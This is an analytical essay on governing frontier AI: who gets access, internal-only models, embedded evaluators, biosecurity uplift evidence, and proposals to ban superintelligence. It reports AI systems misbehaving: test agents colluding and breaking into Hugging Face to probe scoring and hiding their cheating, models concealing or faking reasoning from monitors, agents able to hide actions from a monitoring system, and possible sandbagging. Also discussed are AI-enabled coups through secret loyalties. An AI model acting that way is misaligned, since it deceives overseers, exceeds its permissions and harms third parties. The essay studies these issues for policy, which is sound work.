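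A reanalysis of the laboratory trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), suggests another explanation, based on participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen correctly but only 12 went on to succeed, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

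But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% for all 56. The 29 may have been unusually able, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Still, bad advice from the models seems to have held people back, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

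This makes the 2025 result a poor reason to publish a 2026 model's weights, although only a new laboratory trial could show how much today's models help. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest routes to biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

Even a large improvement in novices' skills would not translate directly into more attacks, since few people want to start an epidemic. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is an educated guess, and forecasters of the original trial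 had expected far more people to succeed than did. But a doubling would matter a great deal even if the starting risk were small.

### Where equal access works best and worst

Equal access is easiest to defend for abilities that do little damage when misused, such as translation, tutoring and ordinary programming. Restricting these would shut out many people who would use them well, for little gain in safety. The case for equal access is also strong when people are checking their own software, because they can act on the results immediately and no outside programme could reach everyone who needs help.

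Equal access is harder to justify for models that can write working attacks on widely used software, because releasing them to everyone on the same day removes the defenders' head start. It becomes more reasonable once the important patches are in place.

The case for equal access is weakest for help with making dangerous viruses, where one successful attack may be enough to cause a disaster and defences take months or years to develop. If everyone gets the same hosted model, filters strict enough to stop an attacker will also hinder vaccine researchers. Releasing the weights to everyone would let those researchers work freely, but nobody could take the model back if a later trial found that it helps novices make such viruses after all.

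## What developers keep for their own use

A developer that decides a model is too dangerous to offer to anyone else can still use it for research, building products and training the next model. If the developer withholds the model from both firms in the earlier example, they stay equal at 100 units each, but the developer is further ahead of both than if it had sold them access.

The developer's lead can also grow, as Howard warned in 2023. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of AI research and its developer keeps it internal for six months. The developer does a year's worth of research while its rivals do six months' worth. It then uses the results to build a model that triples the speed of research, and keeps that internal for six months too. After a year, the developer has done 30 months' worth of research and its rivals have done 12. These numbers are invented, and real research also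 has to wait for chips and experiments. No one would gain this lead if the model went unused, even by its developer.

### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their newest models. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

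Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. If cheating earns a higher score, the model may learn to cheat. Developers try to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Mills' sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or produce a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If that is true, this kind of monitoring is least reliable for the most advanced models, even though they need the closest monitoring.

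OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson denied that keeping a model internal makes it safe and said the company might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

Outsiders can't check much of this. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Mills didn't name the employees or include any response from executives to the charge that they would put profits first. It's also unclear how many employees hold each view, since two dozen people are a small part of the two workforces and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Mills described a debate, and neither company had announced that it would stop releasing or training models. Anthropic had started selling Fable 5.2 only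 15 days earlier.

One compromise would be to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let customers benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers see risks even in testing and using the models internally.

### What unreleased models have done

The best public evidence of these models' abilities comes from mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He didn't say which version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, but Mills reports that it was an unreleased research version.

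Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*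 calls this the closest thing to confirmation available for now.

Nobody fully understands the proof yet, including Alpöge, who has a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, says he expects the journey to real understanding to be "long and difficult". The institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

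OpenAI's best-known result is less certain. In September it announced that its AI agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. In this version an outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians think the proof looks correct but haven't fully vetted it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October OpenAI published hundreds more results from the same unreleased model. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI accepts that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

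The Navier–Stokes result also led to a dispute about fairness. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close, and reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 agents. Buckmaster said OpenAI had followed the same route he and Alpöge took. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies this.

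Even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, its customers were competing with a supplier that had a stronger model and far more computing power. Everyone can use a published proof, but only the first to find it gets credit for the discovery, and few mathematicians could find one before 10,000 agents did.

Internal models matter more when developers use them to build better AI. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

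This estimate doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic's research became. If the work Claude led took no time and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would still have to be done, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower because some of what Claude leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

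### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. No malicious customer was involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

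Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

Vetting and filters are aimed at customers, so they would have done little here, where the agents worked for the developer. Developers also sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this in August after two outside testing companies reported that its models had gone beyond the limits of their tests. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

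Ordinary internal work can go wrong too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't caught, so the company paused access and used what it had learned to write better tests. A short period of limited internal use can therefore make a later release safer, if someone watches closely and is willing to stop it.

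In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet.

Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers, but an internal model may have fewer safeguards than a public one and more access to the developer's own systems.

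### Using an exclusive model to seize power

The people who control an internal model might also misuse it deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Someone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check.

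Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson and his co-authors, identifies three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could have exclusive access to the abilities a coup requires. Exclusive access can arise if one developer pulls far ahead of the others, or if a few people inside a leading developer control its best model. The paper names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

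The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Being able to prove theorems doesn't enable a model to command an army. Rivals also seem to be only months behind the leading developers, which is probably too little time to replace a country's soldiers and officials. The argument is much stronger if internal models speed up research enough to extend that lead to years. Anthropic's 26% figure is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that any developer has such a lead.

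Davidson discussed several remedies on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, including guardrails, monitoring and controlled-use APIs. Guardrails would make a model refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Monitoring would show what people inside the company are doing with the model. A controlled-use API is an interface that allows only certain uses. For example, it could let a defence ministry use a model to find flaws in its own networks but not to plan an operation against parliament.

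All of these safeguards depend on who can change the rules. A chief executive who can order engineers to remove a guardrail or delete the logs isn't bound by either, so at least one person outside the group has to be able to see the logs and object. Davidson also discussed using AI to preserve checks and balances, a form of selective access designed to spread power. Legislators and courts could scrutinise the executive branch better if they had models comparable to its own.

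### Why a company might stop selling its best model

A company may also have commercial reasons to keep its best model internal. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, explains how the best strategy depends on the competition. A developer with a long lead can sell access at a high price. If several developers have similar models, access becomes cheap, and they earn more from products built on their models. A developer with a narrow lead may do best by keeping its newest model to itself and using it to build products that competitors can't match.

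This would be expensive, because the developer would lose much of the revenue it earns by selling access. That was a serious concern for Anthropic and OpenAI as they prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea in an interview that month. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and called the concentration of power with AI "terrifying". OpenAI's releases since then are consistent with what he said, but his statement doesn't bind the company.

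The commercial strategy closely resembles the compromise that Mills reported, in which customers get products while the model stays inside the company. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer was withholding a model for safety or for profit. A developer worried mainly about safety would presumably also limit its own use of the model and let outsiders check that it did.

### What outside evaluators can see

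In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". These evaluators could examine models that the companies never release to the public.

Outsiders had already done some work of this kind at OpenAI. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model with and without its usual safeguards, along with the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the results. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

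In a separate, more in-depth pilot between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the system. OpenAI later told them it had patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

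On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The most detailed account of the terms is thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
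| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a second, broader assessment still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |

Some outside evaluators can see much more than a customer can. Apollo, for example, gets unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the training run.

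But assessors can see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem may stay silent. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

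thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The agreements therefore do little to address the danger that leaders might misuse an internal model. An evaluator would have to look at who uses the model and for what, as well as at how the model behaves.

### Whether evaluators can stop anything

None of the reported terms lets an assessor halt a training run or stop OpenAI from using a model. An assessor can warn the company, publish its findings or withdraw, so its influence depends largely on what it is allowed to publish.

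Apollo has fairly strong rights to publish what it finds. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce, by contrast, can't tell the public what it finds about models that stay internal, and the public has no other way to learn about those models.

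*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a flaw that someone could exploit, and software maintainers similarly get 90 days, usually, to fix one. A delay is harder to justify when assessors find that the company shouldn't be using the model.

Even a government evaluator may be unable to delay a release. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after only six hours of expert work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, then released the model even though the institute couldn't properly test the final version. An internal model doesn't even have a launch date by which outsiders would expect to see test results.

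A legal duty to report could partly fill this gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-backed argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and it hasn't offered to let an outside body reject one.

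A reporting law could require developers to disclose how capable their best internal model is, who may use it, how much of their research it leads and what has gone wrong. Officials could then compare the models a developer keeps for itself with those it sells. To prevent harm, they would also need the power to stop a training run or restrict internal use, a power the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't give them. Deadlines for reporting incidents would also help, but a developer can report only the incidents it notices. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it.

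## The case for a ban that binds everyone

Advocates of a universal ban think some systems are too dangerous even for a careful developer under close supervision. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI systems would be dangerous whoever held them.
2. No vetting of the holder would make them safe.
3. Any exemption would restart the race to build them and concentrate power in whoever was exempt.
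4. The danger outweighs what everyone would lose by going without these systems.
5. So nobody should build them.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth premise, because people put up with many dangerous things, such as cars, when they are useful enough.

A model such as Mythos 5 doesn't obviously satisfy the first premise, because its danger depends largely on who uses it. The argument for a ban is about systems that would do great harm even if their owners were honest and competent.

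### Out of control, or in one person's control

A system could, for example, be that dangerous if nobody could control it. Pinsent Masons quotes a British politician who wants to stop anyone developing superintelligence in the UK because, the politician argues, it would be a rogue power inside the country's data centres, "under no one's command". Vetting the owner would achieve little, since honest people can also lose control of a system, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

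The opposite danger is that someone could control the system completely and use it to dominate everyone else. Vetting doesn't help much here either. Heads of state and AI company leaders would pass almost any check, yet Davidson and his co-authors name them among the people most likely to use AI to seize power.

A machine that obeys nobody gives its owner no power, so a system can't fully pose both the danger of being uncontrollable and the danger of giving its owner too much power. An advocate of a ban can reply that a superintelligence would either obey its owner or not, and that either outcome is a good reason not to build it. But the system could also obey its owner while courts, legislators and the public keep the owner in check.

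Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have something similar in mind. In a legislative outline published on 30 November 2026 and quoted by Common Dreams, he writes, "I believe it is possible to build AI safely", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He therefore rejects the second premise, at least for developers who accept outside checks.

The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk that superintelligence is coming. "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists," she wrote, according to Common Dreams. If she is right, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody can build and would leave powerful people free to misuse the AI they already have.

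### Whether safety or fairness is enough

One argument for a ban is that people could lose control of superintelligence. If a machine would kill people whoever built it, that alone would justify a ban, even in a world with only one country and one company. But once developers could build the machine safely, this argument would no longer justify keeping the ban. Anyone who wants a permanent ban has to believe either that superintelligence will never be safe or that it would be wrong to build even if it were.

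The danger of domination supports an argument from fairness, but fairness alone doesn't justify a ban. Equal access would also remove one company's advantage, and an elected body could share control of the system. Taking the system away from everyone merely to make them equal would be levelling down.

Another complaint about fairness is that a company building a machine with a 10% chance of killing everyone risks the lives of people who never consented. A 2023 open letter, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes in a bill on data centres, objected that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This is a good reason to give the public a veto, but it depends on the machine being that dangerous, so it can't replace the argument from safety.

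### What one exemption would do

An example with invented numbers shows how an exemption could restart a race. Two countries can each build a superintelligence. If only one does and there is no catastrophe, it gains 50 and the other loses 50. If both do, neither gains an advantage. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one country builds and 20% if both do, because they hurry. In a catastrophe, each loses 200.

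If neither builds, both get 0. If only A builds, A can expect to gain 25 and B to lose 65. If both build, each can expect to lose 40. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build. A ban that bound both would prevent that loss. A ban that exempted A would give B a reason to break it, because B could expect to lose 65 by complying but only 40 by building too.

The result changes if each country would lose more than 450 in the catastrophe, because building then makes a country worse off whether or not its rival builds. Two countries that both believed this would stop without a treaty. A race therefore requires at least one competitor who thinks the danger is modest or doesn't care about it, and the least worried competitor determines how fast the others move. This supports the third premise, because an exemption appeals most to whoever takes the danger least seriously.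 But it also means that convincing the competitors of the danger could end the race without a ban.

President Trump is not convinced that superintelligence should be banned. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also promised to encourage superintelligence, but he was proposing the word as a new name for AI in general, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he seemed unaware it has a specific meaning.

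Companies have promised to stop, but each promise binds only the company that made it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would halt or pause development if their models became too dangerous, and that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. This is slightly overstated, since Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that stops for much longer while its competitors continue will fall behind, which is a reason for a law that binds all of them.

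### What the proposals would forbid

People as different as Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as a call to ban superintelligence until it can be deployed safely. The statement is stricter than that, because it would prohibit development as well as deployment. It doesn't say who would decide whether its conditions for lifting the ban have been met.

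In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty under which countries would hold back until AI development can proceed safely. They give three reasons: a misaligned superintelligence might cause human extinction, the technology could destabilise relations between countries, and malicious people might misuse it. Restricting access to selected users could help prevent misuse, but it would do little about the other two risks.

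The campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in several countries on national bans. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its founder, Miotti (2026), urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Banning something that already exists is much harder, because someone would have to find and destroy every copy.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that "advanced AI" here means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence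 was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Developing superintelligence | When there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
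| Draft international agreement | Developing superintelligence prematurely | When AI development can safely proceed |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Never |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Developing systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | When the new department has its staff and rules |

The sponsors' summaries of the bill mention no exemption for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, but the penalties fit companies much better than governments. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and organisations would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A court could hardly break up the Department of Defense as it could a company, and a government scientist could go to prison only if the government chose to prosecute its own employee.

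The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Under the bill, the developer couldn't keep the weights on a server for later, as it could under a ban on only release or use.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

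### Whether the bill covers today's models

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in September. Their first summary covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they later introduced covers systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

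The difference between the two definitions could decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats the average adult at 45 and matches them at 30. A ban using the first definition would probably cover the model, because it matches or exceeds human ability at 75 of the 100. A ban using the second wouldn't, because the model exceeds human ability at fewer than half.

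Suppose a later model beats the average adult at 70 kinds of work but beats leading specialists at only 20. The second definition would ban this model if "human" meant the average adult and allow it if "human" meant a specialist. A regulator would have to choose between these meanings before a company could know whether it was about to commit a crime.

The part of the definition about disempowering humanity raises a different problem, because nobody can safely test for that ability by letting a system try. Regulators would have to infer it from smaller tests, and a system able to deceive people might deliberately do badly on them.

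The sponsors probably don't mean to call current models superintelligent, since they would regulate advanced AI separately. The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" comes closer to describing them. It includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, so the deception item, read literally, could cover models that companies already have.

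How much this matters depends on whether the bill bans systems with the listed characteristics or only monitors for them. Roll Call describes a ban, but Stan reports that the sponsors' summary treats a system's ability to modify its own functions as a warning sign. A ban could take Mythos 5 away from hospitals' software suppliers as well as from criminals, while a watch list would leave access unchanged.

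The pause would cover many future models. If each of the 10,500 chips in the four-week stage of Beam's training did 400 trillion useful operations a second, that stage alone took about 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would apply to the next Beam as well as the next Mythos. But the pause concerns development, so it would not by itself withdraw models that companies already sell. Until the department started issuing charters, Anthropic could presumably keep offering Fable to the public and Mythos to approved customers.

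Casar also says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human input. It is especially hard to say where current practice ends and this begins. A ban on AI development without human input would allow the research that Claude already leads at Anthropic, because people supervise it. If a supervisor approved a thousand decisions a day without reading them, the company might still comply with the ban but defeat its purpose.

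### Slower development instead of a ban

Amodei's legislative outline would also apply to every frontier developer, but it would let them continue developing models. Companies would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before developing their models further, and evaluators would work inside the companies.

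The outline suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would slow progress more when development is faster. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each model with the help of the last, so it produces about three a year. With the wait, it would produce about two. If AI later cut development to 30 days, the company could produce 12 models a year without the wait, but only three or four with it.

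The wait would therefore matter most when progress was fastest. Even if development took no time, a 60-day wait would limit a company to about six models a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. But each model could be a much bigger improvement than the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, similarly objected that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". People could also keep using older models to work on the successor during the wait.

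Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can make it safe. He also considers a pause infeasible. His first reason is much stronger if the owner can control the system, because it would make little difference which country built a superintelligence that nobody could control.

TechRadar reports that OpenAI has described another approach, in which limits on intelligence would rise gradually as safety techniques improve. Both companies' proposals require someone to judge when a more capable model is safe enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody knows how to make that judgment reliably. They worry that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

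Their objection also applies to a temporary ban, because somebody has to decide when to lift it. But a ban makes developers wait until experts agree that it is safe to continue, whereas Amodei's proposal lets them continue once they have passed the required tests, even if the tests miss something.

Others doubt that Anthropic would support its chief executive's proposal in Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October that would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei promised to make advocating for his proposals a top priority, and the company's lobbying in the next Congress will be a fair test of that promise.

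The Future of Life Institute has asked for measures that governments could adopt without a general ban. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) calls for licences before development and release, liability for companies and their executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. Any country that adopted these measures would shut out companies that did not meet its safety requirements.

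### The benefits everyone would lose

Supporters of superintelligence hope it will cure diseases, limit climate change and make discoveries that would take people centuries. Advocates of a ban reply that less powerful AI can do much of this. Casar says his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. The statistician Will Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models so that society can adapt to the ones it already has.

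This reply only partly succeeds, because if superintelligence did no more good than existing AI, few people would want to build it. It would be better to concede that the loss may be large. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI researcher who supports the bill, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should take the gamble.

Whether to wait depends on how much safer waiting would make superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%. Suppose a delay would lower it from 10% to 5%. With about 8 billion people alive, this would save 400 million lives on average. Suppose also that superintelligence would prevent a quarter of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, so that 15 million more people would die for each year of delay. Waiting would then be worthwhile for up to about 27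 years. If the delay lowered the chance by only half a percentage point, that limit would fall to less than three years.

These assumptions are very rough, and counting future generations would favour waiting longer. But they show that a pause is much easier to defend if researchers use the time to make AI safer. A permanent ban is harder to defend because it gives up the benefits even if the danger eventually disappears, although a later Congress could repeal it.

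### Rival countries

If the third premise is right, any exemption would restart the race. An American law would exempt every other country, so the argument for a universal ban is also an argument against relying on one nation's law. Casar acknowledges that some people oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He argues that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments. That is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but not to people who worry about China.

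The bill's sponsors have a better answer in the bill, which would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls to stop others developing superintelligence. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, says China is worried about the danger too. Aguirre says 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September that AI must stay under human control. Trump, however, rejected any international scheme to govern it.

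An American pause might make such an agreement easier to reach by showing that the United States was serious. It might also make an agreement less likely, because China could catch up without promising anything. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He has called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

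### Who gains from a freeze

A ban on new development can also preserve existing inequality. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest competitor when the ban starts. The competitor would otherwise have a similar model in six months, but under the ban the first company keeps its lead until the ban ends. It could sell the best model in the world for years without having to improve it.

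This is a problem for a freeze, which stops everyone where they are. A ceiling lets everyone develop models up to a fixed level of ability, so a company that is behind can keep improving until it reaches the ceiling, while the leader can't go past it. The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence is a ceiling, but the bill's pause is closer to a freeze. OpenAI's rising limits would work as a series of ceilings, giving competitors a chance to catch up at each one if the limits rose slowly enough.

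A ban on training alone would not put competitors on equal terms, because developers already have unreleased models that are stronger than anything they sell. They could keep using those models while everyone else was barred from training comparable ones. A rule meant to bind everyone would therefore also have to limit internal use.

The same conflict could arise between countries. Trump says the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". A freeze would preserve that lead, so China would have reason to hold out for a ceiling high enough to let it catch up.

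## How a universal ban would be enforced

If the United States and China agreed on a ceiling for AI, each would want proof that the other was staying below it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that Amodei thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely, but adds that rivals have checked each other's compliance before. In 1987, for example, Washington and Moscow agreed to open their missile sites to each other's inspectors.

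Companies can't enforce a universal ban on behalf of governments. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI), accusing them of an illegal deal to slow AI development, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Even if the suit fails, the first company to leave a private pause faces no penalty. Governments would have to define the forbidden activity, find the chips that make it possible, check how they are used, send inspectors, and respond to violations.

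### Defining the forbidden activity

Most proposals rely on a compute threshold, a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train a model, because inspectors can estimate that amount but can't measure superintelligence. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill starts at 10²⁵ operations.

Scher and colleagues set lower limits in their draft agreement. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require countries to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ before it began. Further training of an existing model, known as post-training, would have a separate limit of 10²³. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to monitoring. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

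The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to break. Sixteen chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could hardly break the training limit today.

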